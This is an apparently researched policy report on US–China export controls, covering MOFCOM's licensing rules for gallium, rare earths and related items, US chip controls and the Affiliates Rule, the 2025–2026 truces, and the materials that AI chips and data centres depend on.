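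In January 2025 MOFCOM listed 28 American entities, including the defence company General Dynamics, according to Global Times' *China adds 28 US entities to dual-use export control list* (2025). It added 16 more that April. In June 2026 it denied export permits to another 10 American companies, a move S&P Global described as effectively a full ban on dual-use exports to them. MOFCOM has also listed 14 EU entities, according to the law firm CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

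MOFCOM's watchlist is milder and covers buyers that do not cooperate with its checks. A supplier to a listed company can still apply for a licence, but must submit a risk assessment of the buyer. In February 2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on this list, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

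MOFCOM has suspended the ban on the 16 American entities it listed in April 2025, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026. Worldwide licensing continues during such a suspension. In *商务部：暂停实施2025年第21号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026), MOFCOM told exporters that they must still apply for licences to supply these entities and that it would approve applications that met the rules.

### Foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths

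On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM published six announcements, some of them jointly with the customs administration. Numbers 55 to 58 would add more items to worldwide licensing:

- synthetic diamond and other superhard products;
- equipment for processing rare earths, including kilns and the tanks that refiners use to separate one metal from another;
- five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium);
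- lithium batteries, graphite anodes and related items.

Announcement 62 would control technology for producing rare earths and magnets, including drawings and process data. Pillsbury notes that it also covers Chinese people who substantially help such production abroad.

Announcement 61 was the larger legal step because it would require foreign companies to ask MOFCOM for permission to send certain goods from one foreign country to another. Announcement 46 had already threatened foreigners who passed Chinese materials to the United States, but did not set up a licensing system for goods made abroad. *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, a summary by 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025) from the law firm Han Kun, compares the October package to three familiar tools: extraterritorial reach, a minimum-content threshold and a direct product rule.

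Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign exporter would need a licence if:

- it is exporting a listed magnet, magnet-containing part or sputtering target made abroad, and listed rare earth materials from China account for at least 0.1 percent of the item's value;
- someone made the listed item abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets, or recycling;
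- the listed item originally came from China.

The Chinese text of the technology rule, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), does not require an item to contain Chinese rare earths, though the English translation suggests that it does. A magnet made entirely from Australian metal could therefore need a Chinese licence if the factory used Chinese technology to make it.

The Chinese inputs that count towards the 0.1 percent are 13 metals, alloys and oxides of the seven rare earths in Announcement 18. Gallium and germanium are not among them. The listed foreign goods are samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, parts and assemblies with either kind of magnet, and certain sputtering targets; they do not include processors.

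The threshold is a share of the product's value, not its weight. Suppose a Japanese company makes a $4 magnet containing 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 5 percent of the magnet's value, so the company would need a Chinese licence to export it to Thailand. A Thai factory then puts one magnet in each of its hard drives. In a $400 drive, the dysprosium is 0.05 percent of the value, which is below the threshold, so the drive would not need a licence. In a $150 drive, it is about 0.13 percent, which is enough to require one.

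The result also depends on the price of dysprosium, and MOFCOM did not specify which price to use. If the price tripled, the $400 drive would exceed the threshold too. American rules usually apply to foreign goods when American content makes up more than 10 or 25 percent of their value, although some of the chip controls have no minimum.

To make this workable, MOFCOM would require each supplier to give the next company in the supply chain a compliance notice stating the percentage of controlled Chinese rare earths in the item. The official template sets the threshold at "more than" 0.1 percent, while the main rule sets it at "at least" 0.1 percent. The template also covers any independently usable product above that level and, unlike the main rule, has no stated requirement that the product be on the list. MOFCOM described the scope as limited, according to the metals information service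 SMM. That is a fair description of the list, but companies that followed the template could have to trace rare earths through many more products.

#### Advanced chips and AI

Under Announcement 61, MOFCOM would refuse, in principle, exports to foreign military users and to buyers on its control list or watchlist, including subsidiaries in which those buyers hold at least 50 percent. Mayer Brown (2025) compares this ownership test to the American Affiliates Rule. MOFCOM would also refuse, in principle, exports for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military use or raising military potential.

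It would use case-by-case review where the end use is:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below;
- developing or making memory chips with 256 or more layers;
- making the production equipment, testing equipment or materials for those chips;
- researching and developing AI with potential military uses.

These provisions apply to where the magnets and targets go, and do not put every 14-nanometre chip under Chinese licensing. For example, a foreign company that supplies dysprosium magnets to a maker of advanced chipmaking tools might need a licence, but a chipmaker that uses those tools would not need one merely to export its processors.

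The Chinese thresholds are close to the American ones for logic chips but differ for flash memory, where China's is 256 layers and the one in BIS's 2022 rules is 128. The newsletter Geopolitechs nevertheless calls the two countries' thresholds almost identical. The 256-layer threshold refers to flash memory, in which manufacturers stack storage cells in hundreds of layers, and not to the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators, which consists of far fewer stacked dies.

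Case-by-case review helped exporters of the H200 because it replaced a presumption of denial, but in Announcement 61 it looks more like a warning. MOFCOM set out no special policy for ordinary civilian uses, so by naming advanced chips and AI it suggested that they would get closer scrutiny. The announcement also gives officials no test for distinguishing AI "with potential military uses", which they would judge case by case, from a use that could raise military potential, which they would normally refuse.

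The 0.1 percent rule has never applied to a shipment. MOFCOM scheduled it and the technology rule to take effect on 1 December 2025, but suspended all six announcements on 7 November in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025). Of Announcement 61's three licence requirements, only the one for items that originally came from China took effect, and it lasted about four weeks.

### Applying for a licence

Under worldwide licensing, the exporter applies for the license, not the foreign buyer. For example, if a refinery in Guangxi agrees to sell 50 kilograms of gallium to a laser maker in Germany, the refinery applies. Gallium is clearly on the list, but with a less familiar alloy or compound, the exporter would first have to work out from the material's specifications and main uses whether it was controlled. An exporter that cannot tell may ask MOFCOM, which must reply promptly but has no fixed deadline.

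The refinery then completes an application form and attaches:

- proof of identity for its legal representative, main manager and agents;
- the contract or other evidence of the sale;
- a technical description of the gallium or a test report;
- documents that establish the end user and the end use;
- anything else that MOFCOM asks for.

The refinery depends on the German laser maker for much of this, since the laser maker has to disclose how it will use the gallium. MOFCOM can also ask for end-user documents that the German government has issued or certified. Together, the contract and these documents can show Chinese officials which foreign factories use a metal, how much they buy and what they make from it.

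Having to name an end user is awkward for traders. A dealer in Rotterdam may want to stock gallium for customers it has not found yet, but a single licence covers one shipment to one end user.

MOFCOM reviews the application alone or with other departments. Under the Export Control Law, officials must consider national security, China's international obligations, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and end use, and the exporter's record. They may also consider other factors. The law does not specify how much weight each factor should get, so officials could decide two similar applications differently without clearly breaking the law.

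The limit of 45 working days starts when MOFCOM accepts the application, which may be later than the day the refinery submits it. If MOFCOM refuses, it must notify the refinery in writing, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons.

After approval, the refinery presents the licence to customs and ships the gallium. It must later report on the shipment, its arrival and its use. If the laser maker sells the contract to another company before the gallium leaves, the refinery has to return the licence and apply again, because the end user has changed. MOFCOM has 20 working days to decide on less important changes, and the refinery cannot use the licence in the meantime. MOFCOM can also suspend a licence if the security risks change significantly, so an approval does not guarantee delivery.

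Officials may check how the German company uses the metal. The same regulation forbids Chinese companies and citizens from accepting export-control inspections by foreign governments unless MOFCOM agrees.

A few exports need only registration before each shipment. They include items being returned to a foreign customer after repair, goods returning from exhibitions, and spare parts for civilian aircraft.

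#### What a general licence changes

If the refinery sends gallium to the laser maker every month, it needs 12 single licences a year, each with its own review. One general licence could cover 36 monthly shipments over three years, which makes supply more predictable and lets the laser maker keep less metal in reserve.

The conditions for getting a general licence favour established exporters with regular customers. The refinery may sell only to the end users in the licence, and only under its conditions. MOFCOM must withdraw the licence if the refinery is penalised for a serious export-control violation.

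General licences were also part of the trade truce of November 2025. The White House said that China would issue them for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, to benefit American end users and their suppliers. Pillsbury notes that MOFCOM's announcements after the summit did not mention these licences. The regulation also allows general licences only for individual exporters that apply and qualify, so MOFCOM would need some other arrangement to give every American buyer the same access at once.

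### What is in force in December 2026

China has suspended these rules but not repealed them. MOFCOM's latest notice suspends the US clause from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), which carries the full text. The clause will apply again the next day unless MOFCOM issues another notice. The pause on the October 2025 rules ends on 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

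The earlier suspensions lasted about a year, but the current ones last only two months, which is less than the 45 working days plus shipping time that an exporter must plan for. If a refinery applies in early December to send gallium to a civilian buyer in the United States, the law may allow officials to take until February to answer, and the presumption of denial could be back by then.

Worldwide licensing has no such end date. In October 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson said the ministry was ready to keep facilitating rare earth licences for Europe (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). The military ban also remains in place, and the trade-policy database Global Trade Alert records no revocation date for it.

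| Measure | Buyers or goods covered | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony (2023–2024) | Exports to every country | In force |
| Announcement 10: licensing of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items (February 2025) | Exports to every country | In force |
| Announcement 18: licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | Exports to every country | In force |
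| Announcement 46, first clause (December 2024) | All dual-use items for US military users or uses | In force, with no end date |
| Announcement 46, second clause (December 2024) | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027; licences still needed |
| Announcement 21 (April 2025) | All dual-use items for 16 named American entities | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026; licences still needed |
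| Announcements 55 to 58 (October 2025) | Exports of further materials and equipment to every country | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Announcement 61 (October 2025) | Listed magnets, parts, targets and rare earth materials that foreign companies export | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Announcement 62 (October 2025) | Rare earth and magnet technology, and Chinese help for production abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

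## How have the two governments' controls influenced each other?

China has answered many American trade and technology measures with materials controls, sometimes within a day. In 2025 those controls helped persuade the US government to allow exports of chip-design software again and suspend the Affiliates Rule. But despite China's materials controls, BIS tightened its chip controls in 2023, 2024 and November 2026. The US government's reasons for letting Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China are less clear, because officials gave several and chip companies were lobbying for the sales at the same time.

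### From the first chip controls to Announcement 46

BIS released its first chip controls on 7 October 2022, before China had any comparable controls on materials. China first responded without restricting metals. It complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and in May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron.

MOFCOM announced on 3 July 2023 that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. This came nine months after the American chip controls but only three days after the Netherlands, under American pressure, announced a licence requirement for some of ASML's machines, so the Dutch decision may have been the more immediate trigger. MOFCOM cited national security and applied the requirement to exports to every country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told *China Daily* that this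 was only the beginning of China's countermeasures.

Later exchanges were faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, and China announced licence requirements for graphite exports three days later. On 2 December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. BIS also added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American goods and technology. The next day, MOFCOM issued Announcement 46, which nearly banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

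Officials probably had a draft of Announcement 46 ready and waited for an occasion to use it, since they are unlikely to have prepared it overnight. China's new regulation on dual-use items, which had taken effect on 1 December, may also explain the date. The one-day gap between the American rule and the announcement is good evidence that the rule influenced when MOFCOM acted, but weaker evidence that MOFCOM would otherwise have done nothing.

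China's restrictions did not persuade the Biden administration to loosen its chip controls. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened checks on foundries in January 2025, weeks after Announcement 46.

### Rare earths and the trade war of 2025

Under President Trump, tariffs became the main trigger for new Chinese controls. MOFCOM began requiring export licences for tungsten and four other metals on 4 February 2025, the day a new American tariff on Chinese goods took effect. Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, and two days later MOFCOM imposed licensing on seven rare earths and barred exports of dual-use items to 16 American entities.

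China's rare earth licensing rules did more damage than the earlier controls because car, aircraft and weapons makers all use rare earth magnets and had few suppliers outside China. In May, a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. The pressure on the US government therefore came largely from industries other than AI.

The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials expected rare earth exports to recover quickly. When they didn't, Trump accused China of breaking the agreement. China, in turn, objected to a BIS warning, issued the day after the Geneva announcement, that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export rules.

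In late May BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the leading suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell to China. The US government also restricted exports of jet-engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would remove the measures it had imposed while rare earths were not arriving. BIS withdrew the software requirement at the start of July.

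This is the clearest case of one government using its controls to change the other's. It was also an unusual use of an American technology control, because BIS had justified its earlier rules by the military uses of chips and AI but dropped this one after about five weeks in return for magnets.

#### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. In mid-July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

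At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the authorities urged Chinese companies not to buy it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

### How the Affiliates Rule works

Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often buy American goods through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS could list the subsidiary too, but the parent could then set up another. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign firm in which it owns at least 50 percent. The rule applies to companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, and to some under Treasury sanctions.

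The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip-packaging firm and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake is 55 percent and the firm falls under the rule, even if the two owners never cooperate.

Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns half of a factory. The listed company's economic share of the factory is only 30 percent, but the factory is still restricted. This is because the holding company is restricted through its 60 percent owner, and its half share is large enough to extend the restrictions to the factory. If a firm has several listed owners that face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

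An exporter that knows its customer has a listed owner must find out the size of the stake. If it can't, it must get a licence or resolve the doubt another way. A stake below 50 percent does not trigger the rule by itself, but the exporter must treat a significant one as a warning sign of diversion.

Unlike the headquarters test for AI chips, which covers all companies based in China, the Affiliates Rule covers only firms that belong to listed companies. But for those firms it can restrict almost any American product, including ordinary laptops. It also makes each addition to the Entity List more powerful, because BIS no longer has to identify every subsidiary.

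One early case involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The day after the American rule took effect, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions. It cited concerns about how Wingtech was running the company, so the rule was at most part of the cause. MOFCOM then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of parts.

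### The October rules and the Busan truce

MOFCOM published its six October announcements, including the 0.1 percent rule for foreign goods, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. It complained that the United States had introduced a series of restrictions since trade talks in Madrid in September, and that the Affiliates Rule affected thousands of Chinese companies.

MOFCOM probably did not write the October package solely in response to the Affiliates Rule. The package contained detailed product lists and a template for compliance notices, and most of the ten days between the two measures fell in a national holiday. But the rule gave MOFCOM an occasion to issue the package, and Announcement 61 included a similar ownership test for restricted buyers.

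On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software". Instead, he and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with the Affiliates Rule. The US suspension is set to end on 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The US government also halved a 20 percent tariff that it had justified by citing China's role in the fentanyl trade, and MOFCOM suspended Announcement 46's near-ban on mineral exports to the United States.

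The American and Chinese concessions differed in value to AI companies. The Affiliates Rule could have cut many Chinese firms off from American components and tools, while China's October rules mainly covered magnets and related materials. The published terms did not loosen the controls on AI chips. Trump announced the H200 sales separately, on 8 December.

### Three summits and a new chip rule

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The first two meetings produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, a promise to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The meetings also created a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November.

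The two governments extended their suspensions at almost the same time. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January, filing the extension on 5 November and publishing it on 9 November. On 9 November, MOFCOM extended the pause on its October rules, also until 10 January. AsiaOne describes this as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and countermeasures during trade negotiations. MOFCOM also extended, by two months, its suspension of the export controls it had imposed on 16 American entities in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that a spokesperson tied that decision to the eighth round of trade talks.

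On the day BIS filed its extension, Trump approved tougher action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It was his third such approval in 2026, after May and August, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which cites six unnamed sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and other officials replied that China was already doing what he feared.

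BIS filed the rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said they broke agreements between the two leaders and asked for talks. It also promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

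The suspension of MOFCOM's near-ban on minerals was about to expire, so the ministry could have carried out that threat simply by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, Xinhua reported, the ministry announced on 24 November that it would extend the suspension to 27 January.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, pointed out that it roughly matched the end of the tariff deal and lasted only two months. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), which quotes Glaser, also reports that the day after the extension, the US government announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

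If the truce lapses on 10 January, the Affiliates Rule and China's October rules can take effect again immediately, but the near-ban on minerals will stay suspended for another 17 days. MOFCOM would then have a second chance to decide whether to restore it.

### Why did the United States loosen its controls?

Three explanations could account for American decisions in 2025 and 2026: China's materials controls forced concessions, chip companies lobbied successfully, or officials believed that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. The evidence for each explanation varies by decision.

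| American decision | Materials pressure | Lobbying by chip sellers | Belief in dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume exports of chip-design software, July 2025 | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Allow H20 sales, July 2025 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Allow H200 sales, December 2025 to January 2026 | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
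| Add no companies to the Entity List after October 2025 | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

#### Pressure from materials controls

The software and Affiliates Rule decisions fit this explanation well because each was part of an exchange that officials described publicly. Neither had much to do with Nvidia's main complaint, that it could not sell enough AI chips in China.

The reason for the H20 decision is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the restriction had been a negotiating chip in the Geneva and London talks, and Lutnick linked its removal to the agreement on magnets. But administration officials had earlier said the H20 was not negotiable. They may have changed their minds under pressure, or presented a decision made for other reasons as part of a successful deal.

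Fear of retaliation can also stop a government from issuing a rule, which leaves little trace in public records. The Entity List provides some evidence of this. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with China.

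BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had been trying to avoid new Chinese listings since late 2025 for the same reason, according to a source in a Reuters report relayed by 齐 (2026) in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*. The article also cites Philip Luck of CSIS, who said the gap in additions was the longest in more than a decade. Using the Federal Register, Curi and Caputo (2026) found in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that the gap had lasted more than a year by November.

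These reports show that officials feared a wider trade conflict, but they don't show that officials feared materials controls in particular. China could also have responded with tariffs, investigations of American companies or smaller purchases of farm goods. Materials controls were probably a large part of the concern, since they had caused the most trouble in 2025.

This pressure did not stop the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued even though China could have restored its near-ban on minerals within two weeks. But fear of China's response may have delayed the rule for months and made it milder, with case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The US government also left the Affiliates Rule suspended. On the day BIS filed the remote-access rule, Trump said that taking action could cause a "blow-up with China" and that he understood "both sides", according to The Jerusalem Post's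 *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

#### Lobbying by chip sellers

Nvidia openly asked for permission to sell more in China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House days before the company announced the H20 reversal. The magnet agreement also came shortly before the decision, so the timing fits either cause equally well.

The H200 decision is a better test of whether materials pressure influenced chip controls. The Busan truce was already in place when Trump allowed the sales, and its published terms did not require them. Materials pressure could explain the decision only if Trump had made a private promise or wanted to add goodwill to a deal that was already working. Lobbying is a more direct explanation. Nvidia had sought the sales, and Caputo and Curi write that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful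 chips was good for national security. The U.S. government also stood to collect 25 percent of the proceeds, which may also have been a motive.

Nvidia has also allegedly influenced enforcement. Curi and Caputo cite a *New York Times* report that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, after Nvidia intervened. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account in a joint statement, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). They said Commerce began investigating in 2024, inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police in 2025, and then let the Justice Department lead a criminal investigation. Commerce also denied a claim by Axios's sources that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the company.

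The November rule came a week after Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. This fits the view that Nvidia's influence had been holding back new controls. But the scandal also made it politically risky to do nothing, and Morrison Foerster notes that observers expected intense congressional oversight. Bessent and other officials had been pressing for action long before the resignation. Because so much changed in the same few weeks, the timing is not enough to isolate the effect of Nvidia's lobbying.

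#### A belief that sales keep China dependent

Lutnick defended the H20 reversal by saying that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The reasoning is that AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips and find it hard to switch. If they can buy a reasonably good American chip, they will give Huawei less money and less help in improving its own chips.

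Chip companies made the same argument, and their lobbying may have led officials to sincerely believe it, so this explanation is hard to separate from lobbying.

The argument has two serious problems. First, Huawei's output depends heavily on how many advanced chips and memory stacks Chinese factories can make. If that is the main limit, selling American chips adds to Chinese AI capacity without reducing Huawei's production. Second, the US government banned the H20 in April before allowing it in July, which gave Chinese customers a good reason to look for suppliers it could not cut off. Chinese officials' campaign against the H20 suggests that they, too, saw dependence as a danger.

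The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad, which fits poorly with a general policy of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. But the Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and Lutnick ran neither. He may still have believed in dependence and lost the argument to other officials. H200 sales to China also remained legal under the January conditions.

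### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a general account of this kind of conflict in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many people once expected trade to restrain governments because each side would lose from a break. Farrell and Newman argued that global networks are often too lopsided for that. As companies connect to the suppliers and services that others already use, a few hubs become very hard to avoid, and a government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways:

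- The "panopticon effect" is the ability to collect information from the transactions that pass through the hub.
- The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from it.

"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that states that control the hubs of global economic networks can cut off rivals and gather information about them. Its main examples are financial messaging and the internet, but the argument also fits both sets of export controls. American chip designs and manufacturing tools give the US government a chokepoint in AI chips, and Chinese refineries give China one in gallium and several rare earths. Licence applications also give both governments information about foreign buyers.

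A government that controls a hub also needs laws and officials that let it use the hub selectively. China dominated rare earth production well before it passed its Export Control Law in 2020, but at the time it had fewer legal tools for licensing particular buyers or following materials into foreign products. The later rules resemble American ones in several ways and are consistent with Farrell and Newman's emphasis on institutions.

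One objection is that the theory is better at explaining what a government can do than when it will act. China already dominated gallium production in October 2022, yet it waited nine months before announcing export licences and another 17 before announcing the near-ban on exports to the United States. Tariffs, elections and personal diplomacy explain more of that timing than the theory does.

The two chokepoints may not last equally long. Farrell and Newman expected governments to try to escape dependence once others used it against them. An alternative gallium refinery is expensive relative to its small market, but the technology is fairly well understood. Building a rival to TSMC or ASML would be far harder. Farrell and Newman's theory does not predict how quickly either chokepoint will weaken, although much of a chokepoint's value as a threat depends on that.

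### A model of retaliation

Game theorists often study truces as repeated games, in which players repeatedly choose between cooperation and aggression. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) popularised one strategy for these games, tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The suspended rules are similar because each government can punish the other by letting its own restrictions return.

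A simple version gives the condition for restraint. Suppose a government gains *g* by imposing a new control before the other side reacts. Retaliation then costs it *L* in each of the next *k* periods, compared with keeping the truce. The government gives each period's loss only δ times as much weight as a loss one period earlier, where δ is between 0 and 1. It does better by holding back if:

L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) ≥ g

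In a hypothetical case with two-month periods and a δ of 0.9, a government gains 10 from a new control and loses 4 in each period of retaliation. Three periods of retaliation produce a weighted loss of about 9.8, which is slightly too little to deter the control. A fourth raises the loss to about 12.4, which is enough. The example shows why a threat must be both painful and likely to last.

In the model, if new refineries outside China reduced the loss from 4 to 1 per period, even endless retaliation would cause a loss of only 9, and the threat would fail. The US government therefore has a reason to avoid a confrontation until it has other sources of materials, and China has a reason to bargain with its controls while they still do damage.

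Short suspensions may make it easier to deter either government from breaking a truce. If one government breaks it during a two-month suspension, the other can soon respond by letting the suspension expire, without writing a new rule, so there is less time to profit from the breach. But companies cannot plan around a truce that might end in January.

The model fits the exchange between the Affiliates Rule and the October announcements fairly well, but November 2026 less well. Under strict tit for tat, MOFCOM should have responded to the remote-access rule by letting the near-ban on minerals return. MOFCOM may have considered the rule too minor, wanted to protect the tariff talks, or decided to retaliate later. Nobody has measured the gains and losses in the model, so they can be adjusted to fit any of these explanations. The model is therefore more useful for explaining the incentives than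 for predicting the next move.

Tit for tat also assumes that both players agree on what counts as breaking the truce. BIS presented the Affiliates Rule as a way to close a loophole in existing restrictions, while MOFCOM treated it as a new attack. When each side sees its own step as enforcement and the other's as escalation, the strategy can produce a long series of reprisals that neither intended.

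Finally, the model treats each government as a single player. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick disagreed about whether China would retaliate and how much that mattered, and Trump publicly sympathised with both. The Chinese threat deterred Lutnick but not Bessent, so its effect depended partly on which of them Trump followed.

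## Which restricted materials do AI chips and data centres need?

An AI processor is mostly silicon, which China's materials controls do not cover. The computing die in an Nvidia H100 contains about 1.5 grams of silicon. Most of the restricted materials matter for the machines that make the processor, the converters that power it, and the optical links that connect it to other processors.

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025) measured what an Nvidia A100 module contains and found 32 elements, led by copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel by weight. Weight is a poor guide to which shortages would hurt, since a laser weighing a tenth of a milligram can be as necessary as a kilogram of copper. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates inputs to chips from inputs used to power, build and cool data centres. It counts gallium as a chip input, which is true of power transistors and laser chips but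 not of AI processors.

### Materials in the processor: tungsten and a little germanium

A processor's transistors lie beneath layers of copper wiring. Manufacturers commonly join the two with tungsten, which fills very narrow holes well and, unlike copper, does not spread into the silicon and damage the transistors. To deposit it, they pass tungsten hexafluoride gas and hydrogen over a hot wafer. The gases react and leave solid metal behind:

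WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF

Flash memory makers use the same gas to form many of the conducting layers in their chips.

An ordinary server contains about 10 grams of tungsten, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025). An AI server may contain more, but even at 50 grams each, a million servers would need only 50 tonnes. The world mined about 85,000 tonnes in 2025, of which China mined 67,000, or 79 percent, according to *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026). China has over 90 percent of tungsten smelting and processing capacity, according to the commodity data service SunSirs.

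Most tungsten goes into cutting tools and other hard-wearing parts, and chipmakers can afford to pay far more for it than toolmakers can. Chipmakers' main vulnerability is the supply of tungsten hexafluoride, the gas used in their deposition machines. Those machines can't use tungsten powder, and only a few specialised plants make the gas to the necessary purity.

Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some flash memory layers, but the change requires different gases and months of testing. China also controls exports of some molybdenum products, so switching would not fully remove the dependence on China.

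Processors also contain germanium. Many advanced transistors include a silicon-germanium alloy that strains the silicon and lets current flow faster. The alloy layers are so thin that a whole wafer needs only milligrams of germanium. Most of the germanium in a data centre is in its optical fibre.

### Materials in chipmaking tools: yttrium and magnets

An etching machine carves circuits into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that often contains fluorine or chlorine. The plasma also erodes the machine's inner walls, and particles that flake off can ruin the chips. Toolmakers therefore coat the walls with yttrium oxide, which resists fluorine plasma much better than quartz or aluminium oxide.

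A coating 0.15 millimetres thick over one square metre weighs about 750 grams. At the average Chinese export price in 2025, $9 per kilogram, the oxide in it would cost about $7, while the machine costs millions. The coating wears away, so factories have to keep replacing parts. A long shortage could affect existing factories as well as new ones.

*Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026) estimates world mine production at 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide equivalent, most of it from China, but gives no exact share. Nearly all US imports of yttrium metal and compounds come from ore processed in China. Substitutes are generally much less effective. By February 2026, some semiconductor companies were short of yttrium or scandium, according to Stratfor's *China, U.S.: Chinese Export Controls Still Causing Yttrium, Scandium Shortages* (2026).

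Lithography machines use motors with rare earth magnets to move a wafer quickly and stop it within a few nanometres of the right place. Neodymium magnets are the strongest available, and manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to those that must stay strong when hot. China does 69 percent of the world's rare earth mining and 90 percent of the processing, according to *Artificial Intelligence*.

Data centres also use these magnets in cooling fans and in the arms that move across hard drives. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data-centre growth in 2030 could require rare earths equal to just over 3 percent of the world's 2024 use.

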